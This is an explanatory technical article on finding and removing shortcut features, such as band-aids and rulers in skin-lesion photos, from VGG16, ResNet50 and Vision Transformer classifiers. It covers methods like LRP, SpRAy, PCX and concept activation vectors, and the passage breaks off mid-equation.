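# Removing learned shortcut features from image classifiers: VGG16, ResNet50 and Vision Transformers

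## Shortcut features, and what it means to remove one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a skin lesion. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network labels a set of example pictures correctly. Training doesn't constrain how the network arrives at the correct labels, so the network can end up relying on a feature that merely tends to accompany them. This reliance often goes unnoticed until the network is given pictures in which the feature is missing or appears with a different label. Researchers have developed a range of methods for finding and removing such reliance in a trained network.

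In a well-studied case from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), many photographs of benign skin lesions show a colored, elliptical patch beside the lesion. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes the patches as color calibration charts, while *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes what appear to be the same objects as band-aids. Whatever they are, they have no medical bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous. Nauta and colleagues found patches in 8,973 (46%) of the 19,298 benign images they downloaded and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

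Nauta and colleagues trained VGG16 on these images and then pasted patches next to malignant lesions in 361 test images. Sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the network recognized, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same spots with synthetic skin caused no comparable drop, so the patches caused the fall, not the loss of the skin they covered. They also painted synthetic skin over the patches in benign images. The predicted probability of cancer rose in 99.7% of those images, but the network still classified 78.8% of them as benign, down from 99.9%, so it had learned about lesions as well as patches.

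Networks other than VGG16 also have this fault. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) fine-tuned four other networks, one of them a Vision Transformer, on skin images with patches beside half of the benign moles. All four reacted to pasted patches at least eight times as strongly as the same architectures trained without patches.

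### The vocabulary

A *shortcut feature*, which many papers call a spurious feature, predicts the label in the training data but has no valid connection with the task. A *core feature* validly determines the label, as the structure of the lesion does here. An *artifact* is a visible or measurable trace in the image that can serve as a shortcut, such as a band-aid, a ruler, a timestamp or a change of brightness. Experimenters often insert an artifact, called a *planted artifact*, into the training images of a single class so that they know exactly where it is and how often it occurs.

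Shortcut learning is also named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic for German audiences in the early 1900s by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary cues in the questioner's body language. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) applies the name to classifiers that are right for a similarly wrong reason. The paper distinguishes this from a backdoor, where an attacker adds a trigger to training images and falsifies their labels so that the trigger later overrides everything else in the picture. A Clever Hans artifact gets into the data by accident and appears alongside valid evidence for the same class, so it influences the classifier less. It is also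 harder to spot.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for, so it cannot be determined from the pixels alone. Anders and colleagues found that men's upper bodies were the common element in one cluster of "swimming trunks" photographs in ImageNet. Torsos do often appear above swimming trunks, but the researchers judged that a torso should not count as evidence for trunks. In medicine, this kind of judgment requires a specialist. In an example from Pahde and colleagues, a skin marker drawn by a dermatologist has a medical meaning but no causal bearing on the diagnosis.

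The type of artifact also limits the choice of remedy. An annotator can outline a ruler, but not a brightness shift from a different scanner, which affects the whole image. Some artifacts overlap the lesion, so masking them hides evidence. A network may also represent a shortcut and a core feature with the same activations, as can happen with natural skin tone and the color patterns of a lesion.

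### Why training prefers simple cues

Training minimizes a loss, a number that grows with the errors on the training images. A shortcut can lower the loss as well as a core feature can, and two properties largely determine which of them the network takes up. *Predictivity* is how often the feature alone gives the right label. For labels of +1 and −1 and a feature $f_i$, it is

$$\alpha_i = P\big(y = \mathrm{sign}\, f_i(x)\big).$$

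*Availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) takes both definitions from Hermann and colleagues, but warns that availability is much harder to define mathematically. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a measure that amounts to how fast a network learns the feature.

When features predict the label equally well, a network can rely entirely on the more available one. Shah and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), trained networks on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each sufficient on its own to give the label. Performance stayed perfect when they scrambled all 249 complex features, but fell to chance when they scrambled the simple one. In another of their tests, which *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026)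 recounts, each image combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Larger networks, regularization, adversarial training and ensembles all failed to make the predictions depend on the photograph. The 2026 paper qualifies this result by finding networks that do respond to the photograph when their top-ranked components are taken as the important features. A network may therefore have learned a core feature even if its predictions don't depend on it, which is encouraging for attempts to repair such networks.

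Networks can rely on a more available feature even when other features predict the label better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that in texture recognition, networks settle on a few coarse, low-frequency cues although the many fine-grained ones are more predictive. A feature's share of the variance in the raw pixels also matters, because networks learn high-variance features early in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes an experiment with digits in which 90% of one class were red and 90% of the other green, and color accounted for about 25% of the variance in the raw images.

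Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when the preference should flip. They treat the network as an ideal compressor, which picks the predictor $p$ with the shortest total description:

$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_x \,\|\, p_x\big).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the predictor, $N$ is the number of training images, and the last factor is the average number of extra bits per label that come from using $p$ in place of the true probabilities $p^*$. Write $D$ for that average. A shortcut is cheap to write down and a little inaccurate; a core feature is expensive and accurate. Setting the two totals equal shows that the shortcut wins as long as

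$$N < \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the core feature determines the label completely but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. A shortcut that is right 90% of the time requires about 0.47 extra bits per label, so the core feature becomes preferable to the shortcut after roughly 21,000 images. If the shortcut is right 98% of the time, it requires only 0.14 extra bits per label and the switch happens after about 71,000 images, while if it is always right, the switch never happens.

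More data of the same kind is thus a slow and unreliable fix for a strong shortcut. Marty and colleagues point out that, with enough images, the same trade-off favors complex cues specific to the sources of the training data, which may fail on data from elsewhere. Real networks are not ideal compressors, but on digits with planted colors and watermarks, the features they relied on followed the order the theory predicts.

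### Three networks and where to cut them

VGG16 is a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer slides small filters over the picture, or over the output of the previous layer, and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The responses of one filter across all positions form a *channel*. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers, with pooling steps in between that shrink the grid of positions. After these come 3 fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer.

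ResNet50 is convolutional too, but most of its layers belong to *residual blocks*. Each block computes a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$ and outputs $x + F(x)$. The blocks are grouped into four stages, each with a coarser grid and more channels than the last. After the last stage, the network averages each channel over all positions, and a single fully connected layer computes the label from those averages.

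ViT-B/16, a Vision Transformer, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. The literature calls these squares patches, but they are unrelated to the colored patches on the skin. Each square becomes a list of numbers called a token. One more token, the *class token*, corresponds to no part of the picture. In each of 12 successive blocks, every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens through *attention*, with weights that the network computes from the tokens' contents. The final layer computes the label from the class token alone. A band-aid in the corner can therefore influence the class token from the first block onward, whereas in a convolutional network its effect stays near the corner through the early layers.

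The same cut works on all three. At any chosen layer $l$, the network $f$ splits into a *feature extractor* $a_l$, which turns the image $x$ into a list of numbers, and a *head* $\tilde f$, which turns those numbers into scores for the classes:

$$f(x) = \tilde f\big(a_l(x)\big).$$

The numbers at the cut are the *activations*. Many repair methods represent the shortcut as a direction in activation space, called a concept activation vector (CAV). How well these methods work depends a good deal on the choice of $l$.

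Two further quantities connect activations to predictions and are easy to confuse. The *gradient* is the rate at which a score changes when a pixel or an activation changes slightly. *Relevance* is the share of the prediction that an explanation method assigns to a pixel or a neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which recurs throughout this literature, starts from the output score and works backward, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. The shares at every layer add up to the output score.

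Suppose a classifier head computes a score for "benign" from two inputs, $\tilde f = 2a_1 + 0.5a_2$, where $a_1$ responds to band-aids and $a_2$ to the lesion. For a picture with $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 4$, the score is 4, and each input has a relevance of 2. The gradients are 2 and 0.5. In a picture without a band-aid, $a_1 = 0$, so the relevance of the band-aid neuron is zero. Its gradient is still 2, so pasting a band-aid into the picture will make the score jump. A relevance heatmap can therefore show no sign of the shortcut on an image without a band-aid, even though the network is just as susceptible to it.

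### Three things that "unlearning" can mean

Papers on repairing networks often speak of "unlearning," and the word covers aims that call for quite different methods.

*Forgetting particular images* means making the network behave as though training had never included them, for example after a patient withdraws a photograph. Forgetting one photograph barely affects what the network has learned about band-aids, because thousands of others contain the same association. One could instead delete every image with a band-aid and retrain from scratch. Anders and colleagues call this the most naive approach, because it also discards the valid content of those images and retraining may take a lot of computation. In the ISIC data used by Nauta and colleagues, it would discard 46% of the benign images.

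A second aim is to *erase all information about a feature*. A new classifier trained on the activations to detect whether the picture contained a band-aid should then do no better than chance. Among the methods that Pahde and colleagues review, iterative nullspace projection removes the directions that reveal the feature one after another, so that it cannot be recovered from those that remain. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves linear erasure with a single closed-form formula and changes the activations as little as possible.

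*Stopping the classifier from using the feature* is a weaker goal than erasing it. The network may still detect band-aids, as long as they no longer affect the diagnosis. This is what removing a shortcut means, and it is enough to prevent the misdiagnoses in the opening case. Complete erasure at some layer would also stop the head from using the feature, but it removes more than necessary. If the band-aid shares its direction with something medically useful, that useful information is lost too, which researchers call *collateral damage*. The methods are harder to separate than the goals, because some editing methods delete a direction from the activations, as erasure does, but only to stop the classifier from using it.

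### Measuring reliance on a shortcut

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a classifier relies on a shortcut, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and carry the same shortcut. Nauta and colleagues measured a specificity (the share of benign lesions correctly called benign) of 0.750 on their full test set, but 0.537 when they excluded images containing patches. A classifier retrained on images without patches showed a gap of similar size, so part of the gap arises because patches tend to appear beside easier lesions. Accuracy can also mislead about repairs. A shortcut that helps on the test images raises accuracy, so successful removal should lower it. Anders and colleagues note that this makes success hard to distinguish from simply confusing the network.

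One remedy is to measure accuracy twice, first on test images without the artifact (*clean accuracy*) and then on test images of all classes with the artifact inserted (*biased accuracy*). Pahde and colleagues planted a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's field of view, in 20% of the melanoma images in a version of the ISIC data and trained a ResNet50 on it. Its clean accuracy was 0.87 and its biased accuracy was 0.28. The network labeled 85% of the non-melanoma images as melanoma when the circle was present, compared with 2% when it was absent. Biased accuracy can overstate the shortcut's effect, because a large or badly placed artifact may also lower accuracy by covering part of the lesion.

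The other remedy is to leave the images unchanged and measure accuracy separately for each group. A *group* consists of all images that have the same class and either all contain the shortcut feature or all lack it, so two classes and one shortcut give four groups. Images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class are *counterexamples*, and they make up the minority groups. *Average group accuracy* is the mean of the group accuracies, with every group weighted equally. *Worst group accuracy* is the lowest of them.

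Suppose a dataset has 500 images of benign lesions and 500 of malignant ones. The shortcut is a patch that appears beside 98% of the benign lesions and 2% of the malignant ones. The table compares a model that uses only the patch with one that ignores it and classifies 90% of lesions correctly.

| Group | Images | Correct, patch only | Correct, lesion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 490 | 490 | 441 |
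| Benign, no patch | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Malignant, patch | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Malignant, no patch | 490 | 490 | 441 |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **98%** | **90%** |
| **Average group accuracy** | | **50%** | **90%** |
| **Worst group accuracy** | | **0%** | **90%** |

Anyone choosing between the two by overall accuracy would pick the model that has learned nothing about lesions. Its average group accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. If it classified half of the counterexamples correctly, its overall accuracy would rise by only one point, to 99%, but its average group accuracy would rise by 25 points, to 75%.

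*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used these proportions. It gave each repair method 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, to imitate the scarcity of medical data. Each minority group therefore had 8 training images and 2 validation images. With 2 images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one lucky guess raises the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. Group accuracies are reliable only when there are many counterexamples, so most of the study's test sets are far larger and contain equal numbers of images from every group.

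Sometimes a group is empty. No malignant image in the ISIC data has a patch, so researchers usually report three groups, as *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) describes: benign with a patch, benign without a patch, and malignant. The missing group, malignant with a patch, is the dangerous one, and worst group accuracy over the other three does not measure it. Nauta and colleagues found the drop to 0.191 only because they made the missing images themselves.

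### The order of work

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, organize shortcut removal as a four-step cycle. They reveal what the network relies on, model the shortcut by labeling the images that contain it and describing how the network represents it, revise the network, and re-evaluate it. They repeat the cycle if the shortcut persists or a different one appears. They took one VGG16 through three rounds, correcting for skin markers, band-aids and rulers in turn, and kept the earlier corrections active so that the network would not relearn an old shortcut while unlearning a new one.

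## Finding an unknown shortcut in a trained classifier

The patches in the ISIC photographs were easy to test because researchers already suspected them. When no one suspects a particular feature, there is nothing to paste into the images or paint over. Anders and colleagues point out that methods for measuring a network's sensitivity to a concept only work for concepts that someone has thought of. Heatmaps of individual predictions can reveal unexpected features, but a person would have to look through thousands of them and notice the pattern. Most search methods therefore compute an explanation for every image and group the explanations automatically, so that a person only has to inspect a handful of groups.

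### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Many of these methods start from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of one layer after another. Many divisions would preserve the total, so Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, give a specific rule. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a connection of weight $w_{ik}$ to neuron $k$ in the next layer, it contributes $a_i w_{ik}$ to that neuron. It then gets the same proportion of that neuron's relevance $R_k$:

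$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k, \qquad R_i = \sum_k R_{i\leftarrow k}.$$

As an illustration, take a network that computes a score for "benign" from two regions of a picture, one showing a band-aid (value 1) and one showing the lesion (value 2). Neuron A multiplies them by 3 and 0.5, and neuron B by −1 and 2, so A = 3 + 1 = 4 and B = −1 + 4 = 3. The score is A + 2B = 10, which gives neuron A a relevance of 4 and neuron B a relevance of 6. The rule then divides these between the two regions:

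| | To the band-aid | To the lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From neuron A | 4 × 3/4 = 3 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 4 |
| From neuron B | 6 × (−1/3) = −2 | 6 × 4/3 = 8 | 6 |
| **Relevance in the heatmap** | **1** | **9** | **10** |

The band-aid supplies three quarters of neuron A's activation, but its relevance in the heatmap is only 1 because its effects through the two neurons nearly cancel. The neurons' relevances can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut that barely shows in the heatmap.

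The rule becomes unstable when the contributions to a neuron almost cancel. If neuron B received −1 and 1.01, the denominator would be 0.01, and the two regions would get −100 and 101 times neuron B's relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses a common remedy, adding a constant of the same sign to the denominator. Anders and colleagues describe another variant that replaces each weight $w$ with $w + \gamma \max(0, w)$, which favors positive contributions. The choice of rule alone can therefore change the heatmap for the same prediction.

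### Clustering the heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts heatmaps into groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, usually all the images of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them faster to compare.
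3. Build a similarity graph. Each heatmap is a node, and the link between heatmaps $i$ and $j$ has a weight $W_{ij}$ that grows with their similarity.
4. Compute the spectral embedding. This uses the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix containing the total link weight of each node. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues give each heatmap a few coordinates, and heatmaps with strong links end up close together.
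5. Divide the heatmaps into clusters using these coordinates. A large jump between successive eigenvalues, called an *eigengap*, indicates how many well-separated clusters there are.
6. Have a person look at the images in each cluster and work out what they share.

Suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with similar heatmaps in each pair. The link weight is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between heatmaps from different pairs. The eigenvalues of $L$ are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2, and the jump after the second eigenvalue indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.4 is (1, 1, −1, −1), so its signs alone separate the pairs.

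Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique than deep neural networks. Its heatmaps for "horse" fell into four clusters. One was for horses with riders, and another was for wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of portrait-format pictures and one of landscape-format pictures, the relevance lay on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting it out weakened the "horse" prediction considerably, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse."

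The researchers knew about the tag before they ran SpRAy, so the horse result shows only that the method can recover a known shortcut. The airplane result is stronger evidence that it can find an unknown one. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of a neural network by hand and found nothing wrong with its airplane predictions. SpRAy then revealed a cluster of airplane heatmaps with relevance along the image borders. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others, and for airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

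ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many for a person to examine cluster by cluster. Anders and colleagues therefore ranked the classes by how cleanly a linear boundary separates their clusters, with the most suspicious first. However, Delzer and Bender did not always get usable labels from SpRAy's clusters.

### Clustering the relevance of inner layers

Heatmap clustering depends on the shortcut appearing in roughly the same place in every picture. Pahde and colleagues showed this with a ResNet50 trained on ISIC images that contained both real rulers and the planted black circle. They clustered only melanoma images, because with several classes the clusters might have reproduced the classes. They did this twice, first using the heatmaps and then using the relevances after the third of the network's four stages. For the inner layer, they kept only each channel's highest relevance across all positions.

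The black circle formed a cluster in both the heatmaps and the inner layer, while the ruler formed one only in the inner layer. The researchers marked the same ruler images in the heatmap plot and found them scattered all over it.

The measure of similarity explains the difference. Pahde and colleagues compared two lists of relevances $r$ and $s$ by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(r,s) = \frac{r \cdot s}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert},$$

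which is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists that have no nonzero entries in common. Suppose one picture has a ruler along the left edge and another has one along the right edge, and all the relevance lies on the rulers. The heatmaps don't overlap, so their similarity is 0. If the same channel responds to rulers wherever they are, the channel relevances of the two pictures have a similarity of 1. The black circle is always in the same place, so it produces similar heatmaps as well.

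Inner-layer clustering also revealed band-aids among ordinary moles, and light reflections and skin markers among benign keratoses. In a VGG16 trained on chest X-rays, it separated the images that the researchers had artificially brightened, even though a change in brightness has no specific location. However, a cluster of channel relevances doesn't show where the shortcut is in the picture, so a person has to work that out from the images.

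### Searching for unusual neurons

The relevances of an inner layer form a table with one row per image and one column per channel. SpRAy compares the rows, but comparing the columns shows which channels the network uses for the same images. Pahde and colleagues computed the cosine distance between every pair of columns and plotted the channels in two dimensions, so that channels with similar roles lay close together. They then looked at the images for which each outlying channel was most relevant. In the melanoma class, the outliers responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. The network used the same ruler channels when it predicted benign keratosis.

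*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) introduced data-agnostic representation analysis, a method that compares neurons by their activations. For each neuron, it takes images that activate that neuron strongly and records how much the other neurons respond to them. Two neurons are similar if they respond to each other's images. The images can be synthetic, so the method can examine a network whose training data are unavailable. In a melanoma classifier, it picked out neurons for rulers and for white hair.

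Both searches work best when several neurons respond to the shortcut, because a group of similar neurons stands out more clearly than a single one. A person must also be able to tell what a neuron responds to, which is sometimes difficult. In the X-ray classifier, Pahde and colleagues found no outlying neurons for the brightness artifact. Even when they examined neurons they knew were involved, the change in brightness was not apparent in the example images.

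### When the shortcut is the normal behavior

A search for outliers relies on the network usually working properly and using the shortcut only occasionally, which isn't the case when the shortcut is common. Pahde and colleagues trained a network on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and added a burst of static to half of the recordings from one class. SpRAy grouped the affected recordings together, but they did not look like outliers because they made up half of the class. The result was similar for VGG16 when the shortcut was an insertion tube in images of the digestive tract.

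Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX), a method by Dreyer and colleagues, describes all of a network's typical strategies for a class, common or rare. It fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the channel relevances $r$ of the images in that class:

$$p(r) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Each mean $\mu_k$ is a *prototype*, a typical pattern of relevance across the channels, $\Sigma_k$ is the spread around it, and $\pi_k$ is its share of the images. A person examines every prototype, so a shortcut gets the same attention whether it accounts for half of the class or a tenth. For the electrocardiograms, one prototype reflected reliance on the static and covered 50% of the test recordings, the same share in which the researchers had planted it. Another prototype represented images with the insertion tube.

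PCX can also miss a shortcut. For chest X-rays with pacemakers, no single prototype stood out, because a channel that seemed to respond to pacemakers and similar objects had high relevance in every prototype. Clustering only shows how images differ, so it can't isolate a feature that contributes to every prediction. The table of relevances still shows that the channel matters, but someone has to check what it responds to in order to recognize the shortcut.

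It is unclear how common a shortcut must be before it stops looking unusual. Pahde and colleagues give a planted timestamp as an example of a dominant shortcut that may not appear as an outlier. But in their ResNet50 experiment, where 10% of one class's images contained the timestamp, SpRAy placed those images in a clear outlying cluster.

### What changes for a Vision Transformer

In VGG16 and ResNet50, the activations in these analyses come after a step that replaces negative values with zero, so a larger activation means a stronger response. The final layer of a Vision Transformer has no such step, so its neurons take both positive and negative values, and the size of an activation doesn't measure how strongly a feature is present. This makes it harder to interpret a neuron from the images that activate it most.

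Relevance is also harder to compute for transformers. Attention multiplies the contents of the tokens by weights that depend on the tokens, and the basic LRP rule doesn't specify how to divide relevance between the two. Pahde and colleagues considered the available backward methods unreliable for locating artifacts with transformers, so they used SHAP, which estimates a region's importance from the effect of including or leaving out different combinations of regions. This restricted them to regions fixed in advance. AttnLRP, a more recent version of LRP, includes rules for attention.

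Pahde and colleagues searched for shortcuts using the relevances of the class token in the last layer. SpRAy clearly separated the brightened X-rays, but the search for outlying neurons did not find the artifact. Prototypes worked on only one of the two datasets reported.

A transformer does have one advantage: it can process a picture with some of its tokens missing. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so the experimenter has to fill the gap with gray or black, and the network may react to the filling. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used this property to avoid relevance methods altogether. They removed each of ViT-B/16's 196 image tokens in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct class fell:

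$$\Delta_k = \hat y - \hat y_{-k}.$$

They then compared the tokens inside a hand-drawn box around the object with those outside it. The average index, A-TSI, divides the mean influence outside the box by the mean influence inside. The maximum index, M-TSI, divides the largest influence outside by the largest inside. A value above 1 means the outside has more influence. Suppose a watermark covers one of 100 outside tokens and has an influence of 0.3, while the other 99 have none. If the inside tokens have a mean influence of 0.02 and a maximum of 0.1, M-TSI is 3 but A-TSI is only 0.15. M-TSI is therefore the better index for a small artifact.

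Kang and colleagues tested three versions of ViT-B/16 on the ImageNet validation images, leaving out 11,221 in which the box covered almost the whole picture. One version had learned from labels, while the other two, DINO and MAE, had first learned from images without labels. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. How much the same architecture relies on the surroundings can therefore vary considerably with its training.

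On the 12,458 images that at least one model misclassified, M-TSI rose to 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84. Kang and colleagues conclude that misclassified images generally contain more spurious features, but A-TSI supports this only for DINO. A-TSI was slightly lower on these images for the supervised model and MAE.

High scores led the researchers to watermarks, but many high scores had other causes. Among correctly classified images, the supervised model's highest class average was 4.99, for "space bar." Pictures in this class look almost the same as those of typewriter keyboards, except that the box surrounds only the space bar. Ping-pong balls and hockey pucks also scored high, because they are so small that the models recognized the scene instead. A shortcut inside the box, such as a ruler across a lesion, would count as valid evidence. Removing one token at a time can also understate the effect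 of a larger artifact, such as a band-aid, because the rest of it remains visible. Kang and colleagues did not check the scores against images with known shortcuts.

### Several traces of one attribute

An auditor may suspect that a classifier relies on an attribute, such as the hospital that supplied an image, without knowing which visible traces of it the classifier uses. There may be several such traces, each in a different subset of the images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) look for them by comparing three networks of the same architecture: the classifier under audit, a reference classifier whose training data balance the attribute across the labels, and a network that predicts the attribute itself.

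For each image, they compute a heatmap from each network, with LRP for ResNet50 and AttnLRP for ViT-B/16. They divide the heatmaps into a grid and rank the cells by relevance. Call the three lists of ranks $u$ for the audited classifier, $w$ for the reference and $v$ for the attribute network. They remove from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear function of $w$ can explain, then correlate the remainders:

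$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big).$$

A positive value means that the audited classifier and the attribute network agree about the image in a way the reference doesn't account for. Swapping $v$ and $w$ gives the corresponding measure for the valid task. Each correlation is a sum over the grid cells, so it also gives a map of the cells that contribute to it. The last step approximates each image's maps as a mixture of eight recurring patterns, called *shortcut groups*.

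Achara and colleagues tested this on five datasets in which they had made the attribute predict the label. In their ISIC data, for example, 80% of the benign moles came from one archive and 80% of the melanomas from another. They estimated each group's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors (see table), compared with the roughly 20% expected if the groups were uninformative.

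The researchers also tested what happens when they suppress the regions they found. At each location $i$, they multiplied the network's internal features by

$$\gamma_i = (1 - S_i)(1 + T_i),$$

where $S_i$ and $T_i$ range from 0 to 1 and measure how much the location contributes to the shortcut and to the task, after subtracting the overlap between the two maps. They measured success by the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

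| Dataset and attribute | Network | Errors in riskiest 20% | Gap before | Gap after | Gap of reference classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, gender | ResNet50 | 59.3% | 27.6 | 19.9 | 5 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 63.5% | 23.7 | 19.7 | 7 |
| CheXpert X-rays, sex | ResNet50 | 40.2% | 41.4 | 41.3 | 12 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 57.1% | 36.9 | 24.1 | 10 |
| Waterbirds, background | ResNet50 | 73.8% | 24.2 | 18.8 | 3 |
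| | ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 41.6 | 31.9 | 6 |
| Camelyon17 tissue, medical center | ResNet50 | 46.2% | 39.8 | 36.3 | 28 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 43.4% | 31.6 | 28.5 | 11 |
| ISIC lesions, archive | ResNet50 | 31.5% | 25.0 | 24.0 | 11 |
| | ViT-B/16 | 40.2% | 38.2 | 30.8 | 14 |

The gap shrank in every row, though on CheXpert and ISIC with ResNet50 the change was smaller than the variation between training runs. Repeating the procedure five times on the transformers reduced the gap further on some datasets. On CheXpert, the total reduction was 20.3 points, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Suppression without the amplifying factor $(1 + T_i)$ did not reliably reduce the gap on Camelyon17 or ISIC. Achara and colleagues attribute this to traces such as staining and color calibration, spread across the whole image and hard to suppress by location.

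The method requires a reference classifier, and that classifier had a smaller gap than the repaired network in all ten cases, so anyone who can train one could use it instead of repairing the network. The groups are more useful for diagnosis, since an auditor can use them to decide which images to examine and where to look in them. However, the result depends on the particular network. When the researchers trained the same architecture again, only 26% to 53% of the images in the riskiest fifth were the same.

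### Deciding whether a strategy is invalid

All of these methods return only candidate shortcuts. A rare strategy may be medically sound and rare only because the condition it detects is rare. Pahde and colleagues therefore want specialists to review the outliers, ideally together with the model's developers. For example, the bluish tint in the melanoma class might come from the camera or from the lesion, and a neuron's position in a plot can't show which. The same feature can also be valid evidence for one diagnosis and an artifact for another.

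Whether the hurdles in the horse photographs count as a shortcut also depends on the classifier's purpose, as with the torsos above swimming trunks. A program that sorts pictures by sport could reasonably use the hurdles, but relying on them would cause errors in one that has to detect loose horses on a road.

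## Describing the shortcut as a direction and labelling the images that carry it

A search for shortcuts produces some example images and a specialist's judgment that the feature they share is an artifact. Most repair methods also need a description of how the network represents the artifact, a list of the other images that contain it, or both. A concept activation vector (CAV), which points from the activations of images without the artifact toward those of images with it, can serve as the description and help find the other images.

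### Choosing the images to compare

To fit a CAV, researchers run a set of images with the artifact and a set without it through the network and record the activations at the chosen layer. For a convolutional layer, they often keep only each channel's highest value.

Both sets should come from the same class. Delzer and Bender point out that the artifact is correlated with the core features across classes, so comparing images from different classes mixes the two directions. For the ISIC images, suppose one activation is 1 when a patch is present and 0 otherwise, and a second is 1 for benign lesions and 0 for malignant ones. All 8,973 images with a patch are benign, so their mean activations are (1, 1). Of the 12,831 images without a patch, 80% are benign, so their means are (0, 0.80). The difference is (1, 0.20), so the patch direction also points toward "benign." If the dataset had as many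 malignant images as benign ones, the difference would be (1, 0.65). Comparing only benign images gives (1, 0).

Even within one class, the two sets must be alike in other respects. Patches in the ISIC data tend to appear beside lesions that are easier to classify, so a CAV from the benign images may still partly encode whatever makes those lesions easier.

### Two ways to compute the direction

The traditional method trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart and uses its weights as the CAV. Let $t_i$ be 1 if image $i$ contains the artifact and 0 if it doesn't. One such classifier, ridge regression, finds the weights $h$ and constant $b$ that minimize

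$$\sum_i \big(t_i - h \cdot a(x_i) - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert^2,$$

where the last term keeps the weights small. The most common choice is a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two sets.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose the Pattern-CAV instead. The classifier predicts the label from the activations, while the Pattern-CAV comes from predicting each activation from the label:

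$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a(x),\, t]}{\sigma_t^2}.$$

The Pattern-CAV is the mean activation of the images with the artifact minus the mean activation of those without it. If a share $p$ of the images contains the artifact, the covariance is $p(1-p)$ times this difference, and the variance $\sigma_t^2$ of the label is also $p(1-p)$, so dividing the covariance by the variance leaves only the difference.

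A case with two activations shows why the methods disagree. Let

$$a_1 = s + d, \qquad a_2 = d,$$

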